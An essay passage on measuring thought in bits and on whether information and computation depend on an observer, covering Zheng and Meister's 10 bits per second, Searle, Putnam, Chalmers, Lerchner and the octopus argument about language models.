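The figure of 1 bit per character comes from Shannon's later work on English. The typing rate would be nearly 48 bits a second if each character carried 4.75 bits, as a random character does, and 24 at Shannon's 1948 estimate of 2.4 bits. Zheng and Meister defend the 1-bit figure by noting that typists slow down drastically when copying random letters, which suggests that they rely on predicting the text. Meister explained the result to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, in terms of how many different things a typist could type in the next second. There are about 1,000 possible strings of letters, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

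Their other examples use the same method. A memory champion took 12.74 seconds to memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards. A pack has about 2^226 possible orders, so the rate is 226/12.74, or about 18 bits a second. The rates in the survey range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits and for choosing among lamps, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate is therefore not constant, but this tenfold range is far smaller than the difference Zheng and Meister compare it with.

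That difference is between what people do and what their senses could take in. A cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, has a voltage range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, and its signal can change about 20 times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy continuous channel gives

20 × log₂ (100²) ≈ 270 bits/s.

The 6 million cones in one eye have a combined capacity of about 1.6 billion bits a second. Dividing a round billion by 10 gives 100 million, which Zheng and Meister call the "sifting number" and suggest may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. Such figures are rough. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second, while *The restless brain* gives 1 million.

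The sifting number is also a ratio of two different kinds of count. Zheng and Meister count every difference in light that a cone can register, but for the typist they count only differences that change the text. If we count only differences that matter to the text for the eye as well, the two rates are about the same. The light from the page can carry at most 10 bits a second about which letters to type, because the letters have no more entropy than that. The other bits are about the grain of the paper, the shadows and the typist's hands, and a good typist ought to ignore most of them.

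But Zheng and Meister also raise a real puzzle that doesn't depend on the ratio. People can hear a room full of conversations but follow only one, and chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. The human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains, so it is unclear why it can't handle several conversations or moves at once.

### Which differences count

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2024) that the figure omits the signals people use to stand and walk. He called the case for conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025), but expected a much higher rate if unconscious control of the body were included.

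Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, put a number on this for a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in high rates. Suppose the body has 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, and sets them 10 times a second. Then posture alone needs

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s.

This figure is too high for the same reason that an estimate based on counting the keys on a keyboard is too high. It treats every position as equally likely at every moment, but an arm cannot move from one extreme to the other in a tenth of a second. If each group could only stay where it is or move one step either way, with equal chances, the total would be 14 × log₂ 3 × 10, or about 222 bits a second. That is still too high because joints move together.

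Zheng and Meister explain why they did not try to count everything a body does. An observer could measure the movement of someone scratching a toe in centimetres or in microns, and the finer the measurement, the higher the entropy. A task determines which differences count. When someone types, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but a millisecond's delay does not. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) therefore calls the 10 bits per second a rate of "task-relevant information flow", and notes that the estimates assume a natural body and a fixed way of carrying out the task.

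This is a good reply to Angle, but only a partial one to Sauerbrei. Standing on a moving bus is also a task, and every adjustment that keeps a passenger upright affects the outcome. Nobody seems to have measured the information rate of those adjustments in people. Zheng and Meister's survey contains little evidence on bodily control, but what it has points to low rates. Fitts's arm movements came to 10 to 12 bits a second, and a tethered fly trying to turn with a rotating scene came to 0.62 bits a second, though the fly could steer in only one dimension.

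Even in simple laboratory tasks, the measured bit rate depends on the choice of possible outcomes. In the study of object recognition, most people named two of the drawings they saw for half a second. If each name is one of 1,000 possible nouns, it carries about 10 bits, so they recognised 20 bits in half a second, or 40 bits a second. With 10,000 possible nouns, the rate would be about 53 bits a second for the same performance.

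The figure of 10 bits per second describes people doing particular tasks. It is sound when applied to those tasks, but it is often applied more broadly. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* announced that humans "think at a speed of 10 bits per second", and Scientific American reported that people remember, decide and imagine at that speed. Zheng and Meister encourage this themselves when they write that a person watching a film will never extract more than 10 bits a second from it. By their own argument, the rate has no definite value without a task that has right and wrong outcomes, and watching a film is not such a task. They admit elsewhere that the rate would be hard even to define for dancing and dreaming.

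Inferring the rate of thinking from the rate of typing requires an extra premise, for instance that a thought contains only as many bits as the person could express by choosing among actions. Zheng and Meister offer some support for this. They note that detail is mostly missing from our vision a few degrees from the centre of gaze, even though we feel that we see the whole scene sharply. They also cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself, to counter the suggestion that the brain absorbs much more unconsciously. Learning that lines fall within 20 degrees either side of the vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, takes only log₂ (180/40), or about 2 bits. These cases show that people and kittens take in less than one might suppose, but not that the number of bits in a choice measures what it is like to see or what a thought is about.

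Zheng and Meister make one prediction that is easier to test. Elon Musk has said that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers and that implants could do better. They predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second. If someone with an implant went well beyond that rate on a task with clear right answers, it would show that the supposed limit comes from hands and voices rather than from thought.

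### Codes in the brain

Neuroscientists also measure the information in single neurons' signals in bits, and find about 2 bits for each spike, or electrical pulse. Zheng and Meister write that in sensory systems, researchers are quite sure the neurons are communicating about the stimulus, "which also happens to be under the experimenter's control". Romain Brette, who devised the example of the robot with two microphones, thinks this convenience has misled the field. He argues that when neuroscientists say a neuron "codes for" something, they are reporting a correlation they can see because they have access to both the stimulus and the spikes, while the brain has only the spikes.

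The amount of information in a code can also depend on the experiment. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes for a vertical bar and 5 for a tilted one. If the two are equally likely, the number of spikes gives the full 1 bit about the bar's angle. Now suppose the experimenter also shows faint bars, and the neuron fires 5 spikes for a faint vertical bar and 2 for a faint tilted one. With all four bars equally likely, the neuron fires 5 spikes half of the time, which leaves the angle completely uncertain. The number of spikes now gives only half a bit about the angle, even though neither the neuron nor what the animal could do with its spikes has changed.

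A defender can reply that the brain has many neurons, and that if others respond to how faint the bar is, the group as a whole still gives the full bit. That is correct, and a good reason to record from many cells at once. But the experimenter again calculates this using a list of the bars, which leaves open whether anything in the brain combines the cells' activity in the same way.

Separating signal from noise raises the same issue. To measure a neuron's noise, researchers repeat a stimulus and see how much the response varies. Zheng and Meister caution that some of this variation may be a reliable signal about things the experimenter cannot control, such as an itch on the monkey's head. The experimenter would then be discarding as noise information that the monkey needs.

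Brette had made a related complaint in 2015 about theories that neurons convey information by how often they fire. He objected that their proponents look for a number that varies with the stimulus and overlook what has effects in the nervous system, as 王 explains in *大脑是不是一台计算机？* (2026), a Chinese survey of the dispute. In 2019 Brette attacked the coding metaphor as a whole in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints critics' replies alongside its articles. His 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory* extends the attack to the idea that brains compute. Two neuroscientists and a philosopher were still debating that idea in The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

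In a 2019 reply, Gallistel defended the metaphor by describing perception as communication between the world and the brain. Brette granted that one could perhaps treat the first step, in which sense organs turn light or sound into nerve signals, as a communication problem. But he denied that this extends to perception and thought, and asked for whom the signals are supposed to be information. Part of Gallistel's position still holds, because mutual information requires only that two things vary together, not that there is a sender. But "code" ordinarily suggests that someone or something can read it, which requires more than a correlation.

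Researchers at the artificial intelligence company DeepMind gave a more practical answer. They said that their Go-playing program AlphaGo succeeded without any consideration of neural coding, so whether the metaphor is apt makes little difference to people who build such machines. This may well be true of engineering, but it does not answer Brette. If anything, it suggests that one can explain skilled behaviour without the notion he was criticising.

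*Time Is of the Essence* requires that the rest of the nervous system use the pattern, which is the more direct reply to Brette. This accepts his point about correlation and turns it into a question for experiments. Zheng and Meister note that a single neuron deep in the cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey can. The neuron's spikes would be precise enough to guide the monkey's choice, but the monkey might be relying on other cells. To find out, a researcher has to change the activity of that neuron, or of others like it, and see whether the monkey chooses differently.

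## Whether information and computation depend on an observer

Brette asked for whom the signals in a brain are supposed to be information. The philosopher John Searle held that any signal is information only for a conscious being who interprets it. He said the same of computation. If he is right, theories that explain consciousness as information processing are circular, as Tallis also argued.

Searle's main target was computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computations, whatever the system is made of. He made two arguments against it, ten years apart, and they need separate replies.

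### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read. He uses the book to identify the characters by shape alone and to find which ones to pass back. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

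As a general principle, rules for handling symbols by their form (syntax) are not enough to give the symbols meaning (semantics).

Some critics replied that the program should control a robot, whose camera and limbs would connect the symbols to things in the world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) recounts Searle's answer that the camera only supplies more symbols, and that the reply "tacitly concedes" that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. The reply does concede this, but philosophers like Dretske and Millikan can accept it, since they never thought that symbols have content on their own. They would ask whether the robot's internal states have the right causes, uses and history, and showing that a man inside the robot doesn't understand the symbols doesn't answer that question.

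Others replied that Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, distinguishes two causal systems in the room, Searle's brain and the marks on paper that he keeps updating. The marks affect one another systematically, as neurons or silicon chips do, and Searle only carries the effects from one mark to another. If minds arise from causal organisation, there should be two minds in the room, and Searle can report on only one.

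This reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese. Chalmers himself says it is neither implausible nor obvious that minds arise from causal organisation. Searle wrote that "only a machine could think", by which he meant brains and any machines with equivalent causal powers, so he didn't think that understanding requires a soul.

### The wall that runs a word processor

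In 1980 Searle assumed that computers manipulate symbols, but he later decided that this was a mistake. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that nothing is a computer purely because of its physics.

Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, with the right transitions between them. Philosophers had described computers made of trained pigeons, or of cats, mice and cheese. Searle thought this should have worried them, because on that definition anything could be a computer. He argued that the wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough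 wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

The wall is Searle's most famous example, but Preston points out that he considered another argument more fundamental. He argued that "syntax", unlike "mass", does not name a physical feature, and that a voltage is a 0 only because someone counts it as one. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall, but he said this would not help because someone would still have to assign the symbols.

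Searle compared computers to chairs. Explorers might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but it does not function as a chair until someone uses it as one. Similarly, he accepted that scientists might find a pattern in his brain that matched a text editor, but denied that his brain would then be running the editor. He argued that a brain, unlike a computer from a shop, has no user to interpret its states, unless theorists imagine a little person inside it, a homunculus.

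Daniel Dennett had argued that the homunculus is harmless because theorists can replace it with simpler and simpler ones. For example, a machine multiplies six by eight by adding sixes, and it adds by flipping binary digits, which takes no intelligence. Searle replied that even at the bottom level, someone has to treat the physical states as digits.

Searle also objected to calling the brain an information processor. When a car approaches, a computer model of vision might produce the sentence "There is a car coming toward me", while a person has a visual experience. We can use the same sentence to report both, and he believed this hides the difference between them. His objection is close to Tallis's complaint about the two senses of "information".

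The chair analogy helps functionalists more than Searle intended. Whether an object is a chair may depend on people, but whether it would hold a person's weight does not. Functionalists can grant that the word "computer" implies a user and still say that minds arise from a pattern of causes and effects, whatever we call it. Searle considered a version of this argument and rejected it because he held that a physical state is computational only relative to a role that someone assigns to it. But he had already accepted that the pattern could exist and be discovered. Functionalism would still face a problem if every wall had every such pattern, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam had offered a proof of a very similar claim.

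### Finding any automaton in a rock

Putnam had helped to found computational functionalism in the 1960s. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers reconstructs Putnam's argument, which can use a rock as its example:

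1. Observe the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats.
2. Let s₁ stand for all the exact states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
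4. Define the physical state a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
5. Match a with A and b with B. The rock has gone through abababa, just as the automaton requires.

One can get any other automaton without inputs by grouping the seven states differently. If running the right program were enough for a mind, a rock would have every kind of mind that such a program could produce.

Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a natural physical state, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule it out.

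### Chalmers's requirements

Chalmers objects instead that the rock matches only a single run of the automaton, whereas the automaton's rule covers every state, including those not reached in that run. He therefore defines implementation counterfactually, requiring that for every transition from P to Q in the rule, if the physical system were in a state matched with P, it would move to a state matched with Q.

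Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. If someone had warmed it slightly at 12:03, it might have entered a state that belongs to neither a nor b. And if the automaton also has states C and D that it didn't reach on this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

Chalmers then shows that Putnam's result holds with a small change. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new sequence of physical states, which can be matched with parts of the automaton that earlier sequences did not reach. Such an object therefore implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only follow fixed sequences, like a wind-up toy, while a person would have acted differently if circumstances had been different.

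Adding inputs to the definition is not enough either. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 regardless. They behave identically but work differently. Now suppose the simple machine also has a dial and a record of all its inputs. Each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state, which we can match with the state the prime-testing machine would have reached after the same history. The simple machine then meets the definition of implementing the prime-tester, even though it never tests whether a number is prime.

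Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rule specifies. Suppose an automaton has two switches that swap settings at every step. A wall implements it only if the wall has two regions and changing either one changes the other at the next step. An automaton with 20 two-way switches has 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible states, and the wall would have to change as the rule specifies from every one of them. Putnam's method matches only the states that occur, at most 1,000 in a run of 1,000 steps.

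By this standard, Searle's wall is almost certainly not running WordStar, whatever anyone says about it. In a 1997 exchange with Chalmers in the *New York Review of Books*, Searle also objected that without observers, "functional organization" becomes an empty notion because everything has some. Chalmers replied on his website that everything has mass too, but the notion of mass is not empty. The sun's gravity depends on how much mass it has, and a theory of consciousness could likewise depend on which organisation a system has.

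### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers points out that his definition still admits some false cases. If every part of a system kept a full record of every other part, one could match its states with any automaton. But a system with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. No such system could exist for long, though Chalmers thinks a perfect definition would still exclude it. The definition may also exclude too much, since ordinary computers move data around in memory instead of keeping each item in its own region.

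Shagrir raises a more practical problem. Existing theories of implementation allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. A small electronic gate illustrates how this is possible. Its two inputs and its output can each be low, medium or high:

| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both low | Low |
| Both high | High |
| Any other combination | Medium |

If we count low and medium as 0 and high as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If we count low as 0 and both medium and high as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input, so the counterfactuals rule out neither.

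Shagrir argues that if implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, a system of this kind could have several minds at once. Chalmers accepts something similar for a computer that runs two artificial intelligence programs. But the two programs can use different electrical activity, whereas the same voltages make the gate both an AND gate and an OR gate. This is awkward for functionalism, but it doesn't support Searle, because both descriptions are true whether or not anyone has thought of them.

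Another objection is that counterfactuals seem irrelevant to experience. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's: any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton does on one particular run. Chalmers's reply does not address this claim, so the dispute is about whether only the sequence of states matters. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had raised the same issue in 1989. Suppose a machine is conscious while it runs a program, and an engineer cuts a wire that carries no signal during that run. Everything that happens in the machine stays the same, but it would respond wrongly to some inputs it does not receive during the run, so by Chalmers's definition it no longer implements the same automaton. It is hard to believe that cutting an idle wire could change or end an experience. But if it could not, the counterfactuals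 that distinguish a computer from a rock make no difference to experience.

Chalmers answers that these possibilities are part of what a computation is, and concedes that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment of its own. Maudlin's argument is a more serious problem for functionalism than the wall. But whether a wire is intact is an ordinary physical fact, so the problem doesn't arise from observers.

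### Food and timetables

In 2014 Searle reviewed a book by Luciano Floridi, and The New York Review of Books printed Floridi's letter of protest with Searle's answer. Searle held that all information depends on conscious minds. Conscious thoughts contain information in their own right, he argued, whereas books, computers and temperature gauges contain it only because conscious people use them.

Floridi replied that information is relational, like food, rather than objective or subjective. Whether something is food depends on both the substance and the organism that will eat it, but it is not a matter of opinion, since sand is never food. Similarly, he wrote, semantic information such as a train timetable depends on the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver.

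Searle's printed answer leaves out the comparison with food and concentrates on Floridi's statement that he does not know whether the world in itself is informational, only that our conceptualisation of it is. Searle called this "either false or trivial". He wrote that it is false that the world is informational, and trivial that our concepts of the world are, because concepts give us information. He also quoted the book's suggestion that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real". That suggestion and Floridi's 2008 statement that, as far as we can tell, reality is ultimately informational are both hard to reconcile with the modest version in the letter.

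Searle was right to press Floridi on this, but Floridi's comparison is still a good answer to the claim that all information depends on conscious minds. Grass is food for cows even if nobody, including the cow, has ever thought about it. Similarly, in Millikan's account of alarm calls, a call's meaning depends on the monkeys that respond to it but not on anyone's interpretation. Floridi's timetable example is less helpful because a timetable needs readers who already understand words and numbers, so it depends on minds, as money does.

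Searle's claim is also false of mutual information, because tree-ring widths would depend statistically on rainfall even if no conscious being had ever existed. He could fairly reply that he meant information in the everyday sense.

### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, turned the claim that computation depends on an observer into an argument that no program could ever be conscious. 404 Media describes him as a senior staff scientist at Google DeepMind, but he writes in a personal capacity. A disclaimer in the paper states that the research and conclusions are his own and do not necessarily reflect his employer's views. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported more than 28,000 downloads by late April. The argument runs as follows:

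1. At the scale of brains and computers, physical processes are continuous. A voltage can settle at a stable level, but the level is not by itself a symbol.
2. Computation manipulates symbols from a finite set, such as 0 and 1. Someone therefore has to assign physical states to symbols. Lerchner calls this step "alphabetization" and whoever performs it the "mapmaker".
3. A mapmaker needs concepts for the symbols to stand for, and concepts come from experience.
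4. So computation presupposes experience.
5. So computation cannot produce experience.

The fallacy in the title is mistaking an abstract description of a physical process for the process itself. Lerchner allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it is physically, never because of the program it runs.

### Who divides the voltage?

Lerchner illustrates alphabetization with a voltage that rises from 2.0 to 2.1 volts. This is a real physical change, but it does not affect the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat both values as the same symbol. Lerchner concludes that the computation depends on the mapmaker's rules and not on the physics.

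*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) gives the most careful published reply, starting with the example of a transistor. Calling a high voltage "1" is a convention, and engineers choose the threshold for "high" when they design the circuit. But once the circuit exists, the device itself determines whether a given voltage opens the next gate. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts both leave the next gate closed, the circuit responds to both in the same way, and it would still do so if everyone forgot what the voltages stood for.

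Living cells suggest that such groupings do not require a designer. A cell reads its genes in groups of three chemical units. The four kinds of unit can form 64 different groups, but these specify only about 20 amino acids, so several groups often have the same effect. Cells did this for billions of years before anyone described it. Lerchner could say that a cell is itself a mapmaker, since he identifies the mapmaker with the whole living organism. But he also says the mapmaker has experiences, so he would then have to attribute experience to bacteria.

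Lerchner also appeals to information theory, holding that processing information "in the strict sense" requires a finite alphabet of discrete symbols and a probability for each. But Shannon's theory also covers continuous signals, and Zheng and Meister used his formula for such signals to calculate the capacity of a cone in the eye. Calculating the mutual information between a room's temperature and the height of mercury in a thermometer requires probabilities, but no one has to divide either quantity into symbols, and the result is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

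### The melody paradox

Lerchner's best argument for the mapmaker is what he calls the melody paradox. A device steps through a series of voltages, which can be read as a melody, the same melody played backwards or a stream of share prices, depending on the key used to interpret them. Nothing about the voltages makes one reading correct, so he argues that the device performs no particular computation until someone supplies a key.

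Ma and Kanai agree that the labels depend on an observer, but deny that everything about the computation does. Two devices can produce identical voltages, one by replaying a recording and the other by calculating each voltage from the previous three. If an engineer changes the third voltage, the first device's later voltages stay the same, but the second's change. This difference exists whether the engineer thinks of the voltages as notes or as prices. Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness depends on computation, it must depend on this kind of causal organisation and not on labels.

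They accuse Lerchner and similar critics of equivocating between two kinds of choice. Someone who relabels the voltages makes no new prediction about the device, so the labels cannot be wrong about it, whereas an experiment can disprove a scientist's claim that one part of a system affects another. Scientists must also choose a system's boundary and which variables to measure. Those choices determine what they describe, but do not create the causes and effects they find.

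The gate that is both an AND gate and an OR gate is a harder case, because the two descriptions group the voltages differently and both predict correctly. Ma and Kanai would choose between levels of detail by looking at how the system itself responds. One measure they cite is Erik Hoel's effective information, which is the mutual information between a state that a researcher sets at random and what the system does next. If the researcher sets each input of the gate to low, medium or high with equal chances, the inputs carry 0.99 bits about the output. With only two values, 0 and 1, they carry 0.81 bits, whether the voltages are grouped as for AND or as for OR. By this measure, the best description of the device has three levels, and the device is basically neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

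This answer works only if there is a reason to use that measure. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that other measures, including the one in integrated information theory, may select a different level of detail in the same system. Each measure's result is a fact about the system, but someone still has to show which of these facts matters for consciousness.

Bishop and Nasuto defend Lerchner against accounts that base computation on physical mechanisms. They argue that if two different machines can perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that both belong to, and a mapmaker must identify which systems belong to it. But someone also has to identify which rocks weigh more than a kilogram, and the rocks would weigh the same without that person. A property can be abstract, and people can describe it in many ways, without it depending on any of their descriptions.

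Bishop and Nasuto believe that consciousness depends on metabolism, by which an organism maintains itself and so has something at stake. Their objection to computation applies to this view too, because a biologist also has to decide where an organism ends and which chemical reactions count as its metabolism. If such choices made computation depend on an observer, they would make metabolism depend on one too.

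As evidence, Bishop and Nasuto cite a robot that Nasuto and colleagues built, controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. The robot showed no sign of agency or understanding, so living tissue alone does not seem to be enough for a mind. That is reasonable, but a functionalist would not have expected a mind there either, since a small culture on a grid of electrodes lacks the organisation of a rat's brain.

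### From experience to computation and back

Lerchner's claim that concepts require experience also needs more support. He argues that a program sorting images by colour may find a cluster of red ones, but the cluster is only a region in a mathematical space unless the program has experienced red. This may be right about knowing what red looks like, but it is less plausible for concepts such as "prime number". People blind from birth can also use the word "red" correctly and reason about it. If having a concept involves experience by definition, a program without experience has no concepts, but the definition can't prove that programs have no experience.

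Even if computation presupposes experience, it doesn't follow that computation can't produce experience. A conscious engineer might have to exist before a computer can, but that wouldn't tell us whether the computer is conscious. The order matters only to someone who claims that computation produced the first experiences. A functionalist who claims this would need computation to exist in nature before there were mapmakers, which Ma and Kanai's account allows.

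Lerchner can still argue that computation is only a description and that descriptions have no effects. A logic gate, he writes, switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because it hurts. The symbols' meaning has no effect, since the machine would do the same if they meant nothing.

This is true of the labels, but running a program has physical effects whether or not anyone describes them. A computer that controls a car's brakes can stop the car while its driver is asleep. Lerchner would attribute the effect to the chip's voltages, and functionalists can agree, because on their view the computation is a pattern in those voltages, not an extra force. A neuron likewise fires because the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, not because pain exerts a separate force. Lerchner avoids concluding that pain has no effects by saying that experience is physically constituted by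 what happens in the organism. Functionalists can likewise say that a computer's experience would be physically constituted by what happens in its chip.

Lerchner thinks this would make the chip conscious because of its material alone, whatever program it ran. But two identical chips go through different physical processes if one plays chess and the other checks spelling. Different transistors switch at different times, and each change affects others in a different pattern. One of these processes could in principle constitute an experience while the other did not.

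He makes a similar argument about robots. Their sensors turn light and heat into numbers, a program manipulates the numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. The program still deals only with numbers, so he says that calling the robot conscious because it has a body commits the "transduction fallacy". Yet he accepts that sensors and motors can connect a robot's symbols to the things they refer to. This concession matters because it means a robot's states could be about something even if the robot experienced nothing.

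### Simulated sugar and simulated sums

Lerchner also argues that simulating a process is different from carrying it out. A computer that simulates photosynthesis perfectly makes no glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but does not release hormones as a living heart does, because its designers copied only one of the heart's functions. He expects silicon chips that copy only the electrical signals of neurons to lack the neurons' other functions in the same way.

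Ma and Kanai accept that a simulation can match a system's pattern of causes and effects without having all its physical powers. They present their criteria as necessary but not sufficient for a conscious computation. Other cases are less clear than photosynthesis. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives real answers to real sums, so nothing seems to be missing. Searle would object that neither machine adds numbers until someone reads the display, but even then the computer has everything the calculator has.

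Whether a simulated brain would be conscious therefore depends on whether experience is more like glucose or a sum. Lerchner says his framework can settle this without a complete theory of consciousness. But an account of what computation is cannot show which physical processes produce experience, so it can't rule out a computer's processes.

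## Language models, prediction and meaning

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This task is purely statistical, and they can measure the model's errors in bits using Shannon's formula for surprisal. Language models are therefore a good test of what a statistical objective can achieve, and of whether it can lead to meaning.

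### The training objective

At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability q. Its loss is the surprisal of the token that actually comes next:

loss = log₂ (1 / q(actual next token)) bits.

Suppose a text begins "The milk is" and continues "in the fridge today". If the model gave those four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4, their surprisals are 1, 1, 3 and 2 bits. The total is 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, by small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss. If "fridge" rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the loss falls to 1.25 bits per token. (Engineers usually work with natural logarithms, which changes only the unit.)

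The average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the text. If "fridge" comes next half the time, and "jug" and "bowl" a quarter of the time each, the entropy is 1.5 bits. A model that gives "jug" a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each has an average loss of 1.75 bits, and training can remove only the extra 0.25 bits.

The formula doesn't refer to milk or truth. If people put the milk in the oven in every training text, the model would lower its loss by predicting "oven". After this training on prediction, developers train most models further, for instance on human ratings of their answers.

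### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that prediction cannot lead to meaning comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. By "form" they mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. By "meaning" they mean the relation between forms and what speakers use them to communicate, which concerns something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker intends by it. Their argument has three premises:

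1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that contain only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and could not pick out a stick or a coconut if it saw one, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear attacks A and A asks how to make a weapon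 out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller say their argument does not apply to a model whose training pairs sentences with photographs, or to one trained on labelled examples of which sentences follow from which. They also grant that a collection of computer code might provide some grounding through its unit tests, short programs that specify what output a piece of code should give. Many current models train on images, and many run code and receive the result, so premise 2 is no longer true of them. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) agree that this weakens the argument, but note that most of the feedback still reaches the model as text.

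The octopus argument has to rest on its premises, not on how well language models perform. It can look like a prediction about performance because the octopus eventually gives itself away, whereas the answers in Searle's Chinese room are perfect. In 2019 Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give far more sensible answers to such questions. But Bender and Koller also suggest that if models trained only on form learned to translate accurately, then accurate translation would not require understanding. If good performance does not count against their conclusion, bad performance can hardly support it.

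### Replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the first premise. Words such as "justice" have no object to point to, and "perpetual motion machine" could not have one. Even "postage stamp" does not get its meaning from the stamps people have seen, since a stamp could be microscopic, made of glass or bigger than a house. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, a word's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, or how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery. Text contains a lot of evidence about these relations because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so they can agree that the octopus is missing something about coconuts while denying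 that "coconut" means nothing to it.

This reply has the same problem as Schroeder's attempt to explain meaning as matching structure, because two unrelated subjects could have the same pattern of relations. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests how much more than structure meaning requires. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples of words like "left" and "north" in a small grid world written out as text. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the experimenters rotated the whole world, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned from text how directions relate to one another, and a few examples were enough to connect that structure to a particular grid.

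A different reply is that the training data are not mere forms. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has never met Peano, and his only belief about him is false. Luke's use of the name still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model's training text comes from the same community, so its words might refer for the same reason.

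Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny this. They leave open whether a model belongs to the community in the right way, and whether the model itself refers to anything when its words do. In replying this way, they also concede a lot to critics of information-based theories of meaning. The ants' sentence and Luke's have the same form, so any model of English gives them the same number of bits. They differ only in their histories. Reference of this kind also requires little understanding, since people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

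The remaining reply concerns the third premise. Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers behind the grid experiment, argues that thought experiments alone cannot settle what a model learns from text, and that researchers should examine the model's internal states. Most work of this kind began with a board game.

### A board inside the network

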